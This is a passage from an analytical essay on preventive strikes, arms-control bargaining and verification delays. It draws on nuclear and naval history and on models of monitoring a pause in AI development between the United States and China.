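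Builders may have their own reason to delay. Bas and Coe (2018) argue that deals to stop a nuclear programme are most likely either early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when the other side believes it is close to success. An early deal relies on the threat of sanctions, while a late one relies on the threat of immediate attack and has to offer the builder more. A builder that expects the better late offer will therefore refuse the early one and keep building. Bas and Coe find support for this pattern in past nuclear deals. If they are right, serious bargaining will often begin when little time is left for ratification and inspections, which is when q is low.

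Some researchers conclude that a deal is possible only if failing to reach one would lead to damaging conflict, through either sanctions or war. On this view, the threat of a strike helps negotiations by giving the state that is arming something to lose. However, a threat that will become believable only later can hinder them.

### When an attack is not credible yet

Spaniel (2015), in *Arms Negotiation, War Exhaustion, and the Credibility of Preventive War*, asked why some states give up weapons programmes in return for compensation while others refuse. He argued that it depends on whether and when the threatened state could credibly attack.

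If the threatened state could credibly attack today, the builder does not arm. Debs and Monteiro also found this for build-ups that the other side is certain to detect. If an attack will never be credible, the two sides can still make a deal in which the threatened state gives the builder concessions to stay unarmed. The concessions have to continue, because the builder could arm as soon as they stopped. Spaniel's *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (2019) is named after this exchange.

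The deal breaks down if an attack is not credible now but will be later. The running example shows why, with some more invented numbers. Suppose arming costs the builder the equivalent of 0.15 per period. If it arms now, it gets 0.2 in this period and 0.6 afterwards, which averages 0.56, or 0.41 after the cost of arming. The threatened state would average 0.44. If the builder instead stayed unarmed in return for an even split, each state would get 0.5, so both prefer that deal.

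Suppose that a recent war has exhausted the threatened state, so that fighting today would reduce its payoff by 0.3 instead of 0.1. An attack is worth only 0.4, less than the 0.44 it would get by letting the builder arm. By the next period it will have recovered, and an attack will be worth 0.6. From then on the builder could not arm without provoking a strike, so it would lose its bargaining power, and the threatened state could stop making concessions and leave it with 0.2. Even if the threatened state handed over the entire prize this period, the builder would average only 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 by staying unarmed, against 0.41 by arming immediately.

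This reverses the usual commitment problem. The threatened state is the one that cannot make a believable promise, because it will be tempted to cut the payments once it has recovered. No preventive war follows, since the builder arms while an attack would still do the attacker more harm than good. But the two sides can no longer reach an agreement, even though neither has any secrets from the other.

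Spaniel applies the argument to the Soviet atomic bomb. In 1945 the United States had just finished a world war and had little appetite for another. Britain had considered attacking the Soviet Union that summer, in Operation Unthinkable, but dropped the plan as infeasible. In Spaniel's account, Stalin understood that the Americans would press him harder as their exhaustion wore off, so he had reason to get the bomb while nobody was willing to stop him. By Spaniel's estimate, about one Soviet citizen in 400 worked on the project, which tested its first bomb in August 1949. Spaniel cites the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as evidence that American willingness to risk war did return. Kennedy was prepared to risk a strike on Cuba that would have killed Soviet troops, even though a war would have done far more damage than in 1945.

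The model may also explain why the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working. If the Soviet Union had stopped its programme at the start, it would have been without bombs while the United States recovered.

Besides war exhaustion, limited military capability could explain American restraint. According to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, the Americans had 9 nuclear warheads in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. They lacked detailed targeting information and fighter escorts for their bombers, and the balance of conventional forces was roughly even. In May 1949 a committee of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not by itself defeat the country. Whether or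 not Americans were tired of war, the United States might not have been able to win one with acceptable losses.

This weakens the historical account more than the model. A growing arsenal would also mean that an attack was not credible in 1946 but became more credible later, so the builder's opportunity would still shrink, though for a different reason. A harder question is whether Stalin would have accepted any deal. The Soviet government ordered its crash programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. Stalin had just seen what the weapon could do, and he hardly needed a forecast of American resolve to want one. The Soviet case illustrates Spaniel's mechanism well but is weak evidence that the mechanism decided the outcome.

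The model implies that ultimatums can backfire. If a threatened state tries to speed up the talks by announcing that it will be ready to strike in two years, the builder may decide to finish its build-up within that time.

### Hurrying to beat the limits

Even when neither side threatens to attack, talks can also speed up a build-up. Negotiators often base each side's limit on what it already has, partly because existing forces are the easiest thing to agree on. A ship finished before the cut-off adds to a navy's permanent allowance, while a half-built one may have to be scrapped. Each side therefore has a reason to finish as many ships as it can while the talks continue.

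The Japanese battleship Mutsu became the test of such a cut-off at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that nobody build capital ships, the largest warships, for ten years and that all those under construction be scrapped. The United States, Britain and Japan would hold total tonnage in the ratio 10 : 10 : 6. Hughes listed Mutsu for scrapping as launched but unfinished, although Japan had commissioned her on 24 October 1921, nineteen days before he spoke. The Australian Press Association's *The Naval Ratio* reported that November that Japanese newspapers argued she was therefore in the same position as the only ship in an American programme of sixteen that Hughes meant to keep.

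Japan won the argument, and its rivals wanted compensation. According to the naval history website Navy General Board, Hughes first proposed on 13 December that the United States finish two more battleships, and Britain's Arthur Balfour objected that his country had nothing comparable. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Sunday Battleship Blogging IJN Mutsu* (2005) notes that Britain eventually got permission to build two new ships with 16-inch guns. The United States completed two of its own. The treaty left the world with seven battleships carrying guns of that size, rather than the two in Hughes's original plan.

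Mutsu shows how much a nearly finished ship can be worth when a cap arrives, but she is weaker evidence that the prospect of a cap made Japan hurry. Japan had been building her since 1918, well before the conference. According to Old Tokyo, a history website, she also had a special place in many Japanese hearts, which would have made her hard to scrap on any terms. Hughes kept his plan secret until the opening session, so no navy could rush ships to completion beforehand to suit its details.

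The nuclear tests of 1958 are a clearer case because the testers knew the date on which testing was due to stop. *Battlefield of the Cold War*, a U.S. Department of Energy history of the Nevada Test Site, describes the American side in detail. In January 1958 planners expected to fire about 25 shots in Hardtack, a series in the Pacific. When a halt to testing began to look likely, the laboratories and the military rushed to add more, and the series ended with 35. On 22 August President Eisenhower announced a one-year moratorium from 31 October. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, then asked for nine full-scale shots and seven safety tests in Nevada before the deadline. Its chairman went back to Eisenhower five more times to change the list. In fifty days the testers carried out nineteen full-scale shots and eighteen safety tests, with four tests on each of two days. On the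 last evening they had another bomb hanging from a balloon, but they cancelled the test at midnight because the blast might have damaged Las Vegas. The Soviet Union was also hurrying, and it tested after the deadline, on 1 and 3 November.

The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* gives the yearly totals.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | All countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
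| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 7 | 55 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 | 116 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The moratorium did not cause all of this growth. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Hardtack II* attributes the American burst of testing partly to the coming halt and partly to an arms race that was already accelerating. Britain, which had the same deadline, tested less than in 1957. Nearly half of the late Nevada tests were safety experiments to check that a weapon would not produce a nuclear explosion by accident. Still, the expansion of the Nevada programme after the announcement of a firm date is hard to explain without the moratorium.

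The rush also weakened the effect of the limit. Edward Teller, a leading weapons physicist, told Eisenhower in August that Hardtack had improved American weapons by a factor of two to five. According to the Department of Energy, the year's tests had produced enough data to keep the weapon scientists busy for at least a year or two. A one-year pause therefore delayed their work less than it would have if they had stopped testing in the spring.

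Neither episode led to a preventive strike, and neither a battleship nor a set of test results would have shifted the balance of power enough to justify one. The effect would be more dangerous in a programme whose last stage brings most of its military value. A state hurrying to finish such a programme ahead of a cap could complete it before the agreement binds, when it would otherwise have finished afterwards.

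### Talks as cover

A common objection to negotiating is that the builder may only be playing for time. In the example above, suppose q would be 70% with an honest builder. If the chance that the builder is stalling exceeds about 44%, q falls below 39% and the threatened state does better to attack. The objection is therefore strong when talks will run past the strike deadline, but much weaker when they will end before it, because a state that can still strike after being deceived has lost little.

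*Bad-faith cooperation* (Spaniel and Poznansky, 2020) studies an antagonist that cooperates at first so that its target will not take countermeasures. It finds that the target is best able to avoid early hostile acts by the antagonist when its countermeasures are moderately costly and moderately effective. Presumably, a target with cheap and effective countermeasures would use them anyway, and ineffective ones would not deter the antagonist. The paper also finds that an impatient target can end up better off than if it had known the antagonist's intentions from the start, because it benefits from the period of false cooperation. But if that period lasts until a threatened state's strike deadline has passed, the loss that follows may be permanent.

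The attacker can also use talks to stall. Talks may encourage the builder to leave equipment where it is and keep its leaders to their usual routines, which makes a surprise attack more effective. The strikes on Iran while talks were under way give other builders reason to take this risk seriously. A builder that suspects a trap will disperse and hide its programme as soon as talks begin, which brings the strike deadline forward and makes later inspection harder. An attacker that uses talks to gain surprise therefore makes the next negotiation less likely to succeed, both for itself and for other threatened states.

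It is hard to tell whether a builder is stalling or negotiating honestly, and its pace of work during the talks is a poor guide. In 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union both rushed to carry out nuclear tests before a deadline for stopping, while they prepared to negotiate a test ban. The rush did not prove that they had no intention of stopping. After two late Soviet tests, neither country tested again for almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961.

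## How quickly must verification work?

In the earlier example, delaying the expected binding date by one month was enough to make attacking the better choice. How soon an agreement can bind depends largely on verification, which involves five jobs. The two sides need to build tools that can detect a violation and agree on procedures for using them, and inspectors then need to check the builder's first declarations. A delay in any of these three jobs pushes back the binding date. After that, the system has to detect any violation and the threatened state has to respond. If either is too slow, the agreement may never bind.

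### From signature to inspection

The time between signing an arms treaty and bringing it into force has varied enormously.

| Treaty | Signed | In force | Interval | Main means of verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban | August 1963 | October 1963 | 2 months | Each side's own intelligence |
| INF (intermediate-range missiles) | December 1987 | June 1988 | 6 months | Inspections |
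| START I (long-range nuclear forces) | July 1991 | December 1994 | 40 months | Inspections and permanent monitoring |
| New START (a later successor) | April 2010 | February 2011 | 10 months | Inspections |
| Comprehensive test ban | September 1996 | Not in force | 30 years so far | Worldwide sensors |

The quickest of these treaties had no inspections. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would have given some assurance, but they would also have let each side spy. The two governments never agreed on a number, and they banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could rely on its own sensors and intelligence (Mayhew, Bernstein and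 colleagues, 2026, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*).

START I took forty months to enter into force, mostly for reasons that had little to do with verification. The Soviet Union broke up five months after the signing and left strategic weapons in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Russia would not bring the treaty into force until all three had agreed to give up nuclear weapons.

New START is a better guide to how fast two rivals can move when they want to. *Beyond New START* (Albertson and Sokov, 2023) attributes the treaty's relative speed to decades of earlier treaties that the negotiators could build on, experts who had faced each other for years, and a period of fairly good relations. Even so, the first inspections took place in April 2011, about two years after the presidents decided to negotiate in April 2009. On that timetable, inspectors in the earlier example would have arrived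 around month 24, just as the builder finished and six months after the strike deadline.

The limits themselves took effect later still. Both countries had until 5 February 2018 to meet them, and Russia's count of deployed warheads rose sharply in the years before that date. Two states with large arsenals could tolerate this delay, but a state still building its first weapon could use a seven-year grace period to finish it.

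Some kinds of monitoring can begin before a treaty enters into force. The comprehensive test ban must be ratified by 44 named states, and several still haven't done so, but its sensors have recorded all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests. No state can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force. A treaty can also remain in force after its inspections have stopped. Russia and the United States paused New START inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic and never restarted them, although the treaty ran until February 2026.

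### What takes the time

Good verification tools can take much longer to develop than a treaty takes to negotiate. The Group of Scientific Experts, an international body that developed methods for detecting nuclear tests, worked for two decades before the comprehensive test ban, according to Daley. Sometimes a tool that governments developed for other purposes makes a treaty possible. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that talks on freezing nuclear forces failed in 1964 and similar talks succeeded in 1972 because satellites had by then improved enough for each side to watch the other.

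An AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour, give no outward sign of what the model will do. Missile inspectors could measure physical differences. The INF treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which had an identical first stage, and Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) describes how inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons. Weights allow no such test, so proposals for AI agreements tend to monitor compute. Data centres and their power supplies are visible, and Daley describes hardware that could use cryptography to confirm how much computing it had done without revealing the details.

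Agreeing on procedures is slow because the two sides must settle where inspectors may go, what they may measure and how much warning they must give. START I's inspection protocol ran to 74 pages. Coe and Vaynman report that negotiators in the INF talks kept arguing over inspections until the very end, after they had settled the limits.

Inspectors can check the first declarations fairly quickly. The INF treaty allowed them ninety days from its entry into force to visit the missile bases on each side's list. Searching for sites that are not on the list has no natural end date. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, explains that nuclear inspectors rely partly on tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret facilities, and then investigate the suspect site. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq hid parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological weapons programme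 from some of the most intrusive inspections ever attempted. According to Coe and Vaynman, these came to light only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995 after a family quarrel.

### A pause in which time runs out

Once inspections are running, they must find a violation before the cheat can gain a decisive advantage. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) works out how much time that allows during a pause in AI development. Gan considers a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Both have agreed to stop making their most advanced systems more capable, as the United States and China would under Plan A, the proposal Gan tests. Even if both comply, the time available to catch a cheat shrinks.

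1. The pause stops research on more capable systems, but it does not stop either country from building data centres. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Because extra compute brings diminishing returns, the capacity to do research doubles only every year.
2. A follower catches up with a halted leader through its own research and through diffusion, meaning ideas that spread from the leader. Diffusion supplies 81% of its progress at first but fades as the gap closes. The follower therefore needs 12 months to catch up, although it is only six months behind.
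3. While both countries comply, neither system improves, so the gap between them stays the same.
4. A follower that secretly resumes work after a year has the same distance to cover and twice the research capacity. It catches up in 8.61 months. After two years it has four times the capacity and needs 5.74 months.

The visible gap between the leader and the follower is therefore a poor measure of safety. In Powell's model, the balance of power itself shifts from one period to the next. Here the balance looks stable, but one side could upset it faster as the pause goes on. A fixed detection deadline for inspectors fails for the same reason. At the start of the pause, finding a secret programme within ten months is soon enough. If the programme began a year into the pause, the follower would overtake the leader before inspectors found it.

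### How much monitoring both sides would accept

Gan then asks whether two countries would pay for enough monitoring to prevent cheating. In the main example, each country gets 2.5 if both keep to the pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that breaks out while the other waits gets 3.2 and leaves the other with 0.6. If monitors find the breakout in time, the other country resumes development, and both get 1.0, as in a race.

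The deterrence bound is the least monitoring that makes cheating unattractive. Keeping the pause is at least as good as cheating when

2.5 ≥ (chance of detection) × 1.0 + (1 − chance of detection) × 3.2.

This requires a 32% chance of detection before the response window closes. Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of findings it would produce per month if a country were cheating. The chance of at least one finding within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), so m must be at least 0.383/w. If the window halves, the two countries need twice as much monitoring.

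The participation bound is the highest level of monitoring, m, that both countries would accept. Each gains 1.5 from a pause compared with a race, and in Gan's model monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m. Neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.0556.

The two bounds meet at a window of 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth.

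| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Value of the pause after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0 to each country, so both would pay for monitoring up to month 18.9 but not after that.

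Halving the cost of monitoring reduces the critical window to 3.45 months and keeps cooperation supportable through month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a cheat to catch up before it ends. Doubling the cost raises the critical window to 13.79 months, which is longer than the follower needs to catch up even on the first day, so the pause can never start. A slow response also shortens the period in which cooperation is supportable. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, that period ends at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

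Closely matched rivals have less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months using only its own research. It is quicker than the leader was over the same ground because it has more compute than the leader had then. In general, if such a follower breaks out d months into the pause, it needs

12 × log₂(1 + 0.293 × 2^(−d/12)) months.

A pause with this rival could not start at the original cost of monitoring. It could start at half that cost, but by this formula the catch-up time would fall below the critical window after about five months.

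When countries have equal capabilities, any secret progress immediately puts the cheater ahead, so a pause is possible only if a small lead is not decisive. Cooperation can be sustained until month 12.4 if a cheater would need to make as much progress as used to take a year before its lead mattered, but it can never be sustained if six months' worth would be enough.

### How far to trust the dates

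A secret programme launched later catches up sooner because compute grows, but the dates depend on numbers that Gan chose. Gan says that no evidence guides the choice of how much each country values survival and strategic control. The growth path comes largely from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than from measurements of either country. The model also leaves out false alarms, a large omission given the one over Iraq.

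The result depends heavily on the assumed risks. The main example gives a race a 40% chance of catastrophe, but the scenario itself implies 80%, compared with 2.3% for a 36-month pause. At those risks, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than start a race, so its threat to respond would not deter cheating. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. Cooperation can then be sustained from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

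Gan also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, which it may not be. In the same calibration, a follower that broke out on the first day would overtake a leader that waited the full three years, but the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, because it does research much faster once it restarts. The calculation therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable, for instance because the country holding it could use it straight away.

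In the model, monitoring can also deter breakouts without giving reliable warning of them. At the deterrence bound, 68% of breakouts would succeed before anyone found them. Even if the two countries bought as much monitoring as they were willing to pay for, Gan's formula implies that they would catch only about 49% of breakouts in time at the start of the pause. A government might accept this if it trusts its rival to weigh the costs, but not if it wants timely warning whatever its rival is thinking. A government that wants such warning would not see the agreement as really binding, even once it was in force.

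### Before the pause begins

In Gan's scenario the pause has already started, whereas a threatened state usually considers a preventive strike before that point. Some of the reasoning still applies. The threatened state should ask both how far the builder has got and how fast it could move. More compute makes the inspectors' task harder, so a verification system that negotiators design for a ten-month window may face a shorter one by the time it works.

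The dates do not apply before a pause, because both countries are still improving their systems, which changes the gap between them, and no agreed monitoring exists. The 6.89 months measures the time needed to respond to a breakout from a pause that both sides have accepted, so it cannot serve as a deadline for concluding an agreement.

The response is also different. Gan's leader resumes its own research, which it can do as long as it is still ahead, but a state planning a strike has to act before its strike deadline, which may pass long before the builder catches up.

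Suppose we change Gan's example slightly so that a cheat expects to be attacked if detected, which would leave it with 0 instead of 1.0. A 22% chance of detection would then be enough to deter cheating, and the critical window would fall from 6.89 months to just under 4.5. The threat of a strike would therefore make monitoring more effective, if the builder still agreed to be monitored. But a builder that fears an attack has reason to worry about what inspectors will learn. Gan's model leaves out this concern because monitoring in it uses resources but reveals no secrets.

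### When inspections reveal targets

Coe and Vaynman think this problem is the main reason why arms control is so rare. In an agreement with inspections, the threatened state needs enough access to be confident of detecting cheating, but the builder needs to be sure that the same access will not make attacking it more attractive. Inspectors may recruit informants, help to organise a coup or, in Coe and Vaynman's words, gather "targeting intelligence for limited strikes".

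In the earlier example, the threatened state expects 60% of the prize from an attack, so it will keep an agreement that gives it 65%. If inspectors learn where the builder keeps its most important equipment, and this raises the threatened state's chance of winning from 70% to 80%, an attack becomes worth 70% of the prize and the agreement is no longer safe for the builder.

The builder could offer the threatened state a larger share to keep it from attacking with the inspectors' information, but only up to a point, because the builder could instead expel the inspectors and arm. If what the threatened state could get by attacking with that information and what the builder could get by expelling the inspectors and arming add up to more than the whole prize, no agreement with that level of access can work.

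Coe and Vaynman find that without this trade-off, a workable agreement would always exist, however quickly the builder could arm, because the threatened state could demand near-perfect monitoring and would learn of any cheating almost at once. Their result differs from Gan's partly because they treat the money spent on monitoring as negligible compared with the cost of an arms race. It is not yet clear which cost would be the bigger obstacle for AI.

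The builder may be most exposed when it first declares its sites, because it does not yet know whether the other side will keep its word. The declaration could also reveal equipment that the threatened state could not otherwise have found, which would push back that state's strike deadline. Waiting would then be safer for the threatened state, but a later attack would also be more effective.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's main evidence. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, they argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors chiefly to protect Saddam, not to hide weapons. Most of the obstruction took place at his palaces and at the Special Security Organization, which guarded him and had also been responsible for hiding weapons work. His fears had some basis, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Senior American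 officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide.

Debs and Monteiro argued that inspectors could not prove that Iraq was not arming. Coe and Vaynman reply that enough inspectors could have done so, as the Iraq Survey Group did after the invasion. The comparison favors their argument a little, because the group worked in a country whose government had fallen. Coe and Vaynman also claim that there would have been no war without the trade-off. That claim is hard to reconcile with how little the inspectors' last reports changed minds in Washington, even though Iraq had by then let them into the palaces.

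The INF treaty is a more encouraging case. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same access to American factories. In the second round of talks, American officials instead proposed a sensor at a single missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. The Soviet leadership, meanwhile, decided that its generals were resisting inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military secrets. The two governments signed the treaty in 1987, accepting that some cheating might go undetected because they thought they would detect enough of it.

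### Monitoring AI without exposing it

Daley applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to a possible agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any AI training run that used more than a set amount of compute, and a joint technical body would check the records. The agreement would aim to prevent surprises and would not limit what either country could build.

To check that a run had stayed below the threshold, monitors might need to know how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. They could also learn from this how fast the country can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. A planner choosing targets for a strike would want much the same information. An attacker might already know where most large data centres are, because they are hard to hide,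 but could learn a good deal from inspectors about which ones matter.

Better technology does not necessarily solve this. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) pointed out that improved monitoring can make agreements harder to reach, because a rival can use the information against the state that supplies it. Daley goes further and describes a cycle. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. During the debates on a nuclear test ban, opponents pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but nobody could be sure how practical it was, so opponents could always demand stricter verification. AI may speed up the cycle because it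 can extract more from the same data, including data that a rival has stored for years.

Daley argues from history, not from tests of any AI monitoring system. The INF sensor is evidence that the cycle can be broken with a tool that checks one narrow fact and reveals almost nothing else. Daley wants AI monitoring to have a similar property, which he calls filterability, meaning that the inspected country can check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of this kind in six limited verification tasks, but Daley calls it conjecture that such methods would work against a hostile government. AMC Insights (2026) draws on data from past arms agreements to suggest, more modestly, that AI rules are most feasible if they rely on a larger number of compliance measures rather than on more intrusive inspections. That would be safer for the builder,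 but it might not reassure a government already considering a strike.

Monitors must discover a forbidden training run before the model has been trained and copied, or they will be too late to stop the violation. Daley therefore calls for checks during training and a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity. Even these measures may miss some advances, because developers can now make a model more capable without a new training run by giving it more computing time to work on each problem. Inspectors would have to keep revising what they measure.

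Daley thinks his agreement is most plausible when neither country expects a temporary lead to become permanent. But that is also when a country would gain least from a preventive strike. If a lead would be permanent, the country behind has the strongest reason to strike, and the country ahead has the least reason to give warning of its progress.

The United States and China have so far agreed to much less than Daley proposes. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that neither includes any means of verification or enforcement. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, argues for preparing the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts. Daley also wants joint testing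 to start before governments harden their positions, in short rounds that experts can revise as the technology changes. Some of that work could begin unofficially, which would leave less to do between signing and the first inspection.

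## What have states done while a rival was building up?

In the models, a threatened state is most tempted to attack when its last chance to strike comes before any agreement can bind. Nuclear weapons programmes are the best historical comparison, because rivals have watched several of them from an early stage, debated whether to bomb them, and in some cases negotiated at the same time.

### Attacks carried out and attacks considered

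Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, analysed cases from 1941 to 2000. They counted an attack if a government used force against facilities related to another country's nuclear weapons programme to delay it. They also counted governments that held back after seriously considering an attack, which meant that a leader or cabinet-level official had authorised a strike, asked another country to cooperate in one, or argued for one in private.

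In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, a chapter from about 2012, Fuhrmann finds more than a dozen attacks on the nuclear facilities of states without nuclear weapons. All but a handful took place during wars already under way. The table groups his main cases by decade.

| Decade | Attacked | Considered attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 1940s | Britain and its allies, a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway | |
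| 1960s | | United States, China; Egypt, Israel |
| 1970s | | Soviet Union, South Africa |
| 1980s | Iran and Israel, Iraq; Iraq, Iran | India, Pakistan; Pakistan, India |
| 1990s | United States and Britain, Iraq | South Korea and United States, North Korea |
| 2000s | Israel, Syria | United States, Syria (disputed) |

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack a rival's nuclear program, or seriously consider it, if the two had a history of violent conflict, if the rival was highly authoritarian, and if their foreign policy interests diverged. For example, Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, although Algeria was hostile and may have wanted a bomb. Fuhrmann thinks this was partly because the two had not fought a major war.

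The link between violent conflict and attacks on nuclear sites is statistically solid, with a coefficient of 2.845 and a standard error of 1.006. Fox and colleagues got the same figures in 2020 when they reran the original data and code. Their rerun confirms the calculation but not the coding of the cases, which matters because countries at war bomb many kinds of targets. Iraq, for example, bombed Iran's unfinished power plant at Bushehr several times in the 1980s as part of a wider campaign against economic and industrial targets. Some of the link may therefore have little to do with fear of a future nuclear weapon.

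The evidence on cost fits the models less well. In the attack condition, the cost of war matters most, and Fuhrmann describes several governments that held back because an attack looked too costly or too likely to fail. Yet he notes that many of the cost and feasibility factors were not statistically significant. With so few cases, the analysis could easily miss a real effect. Costs are also hard to measure from outside, because the relevant costs are those the threatened state expected at the time.

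### What a count of strikes leaves out

Governments seem to take preventive attacks seriously more often than a list of strikes would suggest, because the list leaves out attacks they considered but didn't carry out. Indian leaders considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in 1982, 1984 and 1986–87, and Indira Gandhi approved a plan that India dropped at the last minute.

The count also misses cases in which deterrence or diplomacy worked. A state that stays unarmed because it expects an attack has no programme to bomb, and a government that gives up a strike because talks succeeded looks just like one that never had a reason to strike.

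Including strikes that governments considered helps, but some leaders never consider one. Volpe (2018), in *Article Review 91*, discusses a study by the political scientist Rachel Whitlark that treats considering force and using it as separate stages. She codes a president as considering force if he has the national security staff work on it and asks for feasibility studies. By that test, five presidents never considered attacking an obvious target: Truman (the Soviet Union), Johnson (China), Carter (Pakistan), George H. W. Bush (North Korea) and George W. Bush (Syria).

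The last of these shows how much the definition matters. In 2007 the Israeli prime minister asked George W. Bush to bomb Syria's reactor. Bush wrote in his memoirs that the mission would have been easy for the air force, but an unannounced attack on a sovereign country would cause "severe blowback". He plainly considered a strike, even if he ordered no study of the kind Whitlark looks for.

Whitlark argues that a president who thinks nuclear weapons make states cautious, and that this particular rival can be deterred, may never ask for military options. Volpe finds this persuasive for some leaders but doubts that it explains why preventive strikes are so rare, since few American officials have been so relaxed about proliferation. Dick Cheney and Paul Wolfowitz, senior officials under the elder Bush, were very concerned about it. Yet that administration would not consider using force against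 North Korea, because officials thought that even discussing it could endanger their diplomacy. Talks can therefore lead officials to rule out a strike before anyone has weighed its advantages and disadvantages.

### China, 1963–64

China's nuclear build-up was well advanced when John F. Kennedy became president. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that Cuba and the Chinese nuclear programme were the two issues foremost in the president's mind. Kennedy's government considered bombing the Chinese nuclear sites, possibly with tactical nuclear weapons. American officials also discussed military action with senior Taiwanese officials, according to the National Security Archive (2001), a research group that publishes declassified documents. Another proposal was to send Taiwanese saboteurs to the mainland.

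The United States had trouble judging where to strike China's nuclear program and how soon it would have to act. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) describes a huge American intelligence effort that left important gaps. Analysts expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so an air raid on the suspected plutonium site would have missed the source of the bomb's material. In an August 1964 intelligence estimate, analysts judged that a test was more likely after the end of the year than before it, but China tested on 16 October.

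The United States held no talks with China on limiting its nuclear programme and approached Moscow instead. In July 1963 Kennedy told Averell Harriman, who was there to negotiate the partial test ban, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Burr and Richelson think Kennedy had in mind joint political and, if necessary, military action, while Lawrence Freedman thinks he had no specific plan and was not pressing for a strike. Khrushchev showed no interest. The test ban went ahead without China, so it gave Washington no assurance about the programme that worried Kennedy most.

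That October a State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb need not restrict American responses to aggression in Asia, and that even Chinese long-range missiles would not remove America's basic advantage, according to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). The United States would still mostly face border wars and support for revolutionaries. The study did accept that a bomb would have "direct military value" to China by deterring attacks on its territory, as a later National Security Archive collection points out. In the models' terms, the predicted power shift was too small to justify a war.

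Lyndon Johnson, who became president after Kennedy's murder in November 1963, decided against an attack. In September 1964 his senior advisers agreed they would rather let China test a nuclear weapon than start an unprovoked war to stop it. They were still willing to ask Moscow about joint action, but Moscow again showed no interest.

Whitlark attributes the decision to Johnson's milder view of proliferation. Volpe suggests instead that Johnson reviewed the options Kennedy had ordered and concluded that it was too late. Volpe adds that a committee Johnson appointed after the Chinese test still examined using force to eliminate China's nuclear capability. The evidence doesn't clearly show whether Johnson thought the shift was small or thought it was too late to act. American officials also thought the consequences of an attack would be too severe, so the October study wasn't the only reason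 for the decision, although the title of The Diplomat's article implies it was.

### Iraq, 1981

Israel faced a much simpler target. Iraq had bought the Osirak reactor from France and relied heavily on it, so destroying one building would set back most of its known nuclear programme. As early as 1977, Israel asked Iran, then still under the Shah, to join in attacks on Iraqi nuclear sites, but Iran declined. Iranian aircraft bombed Osirak in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran, but caused only minor damage.

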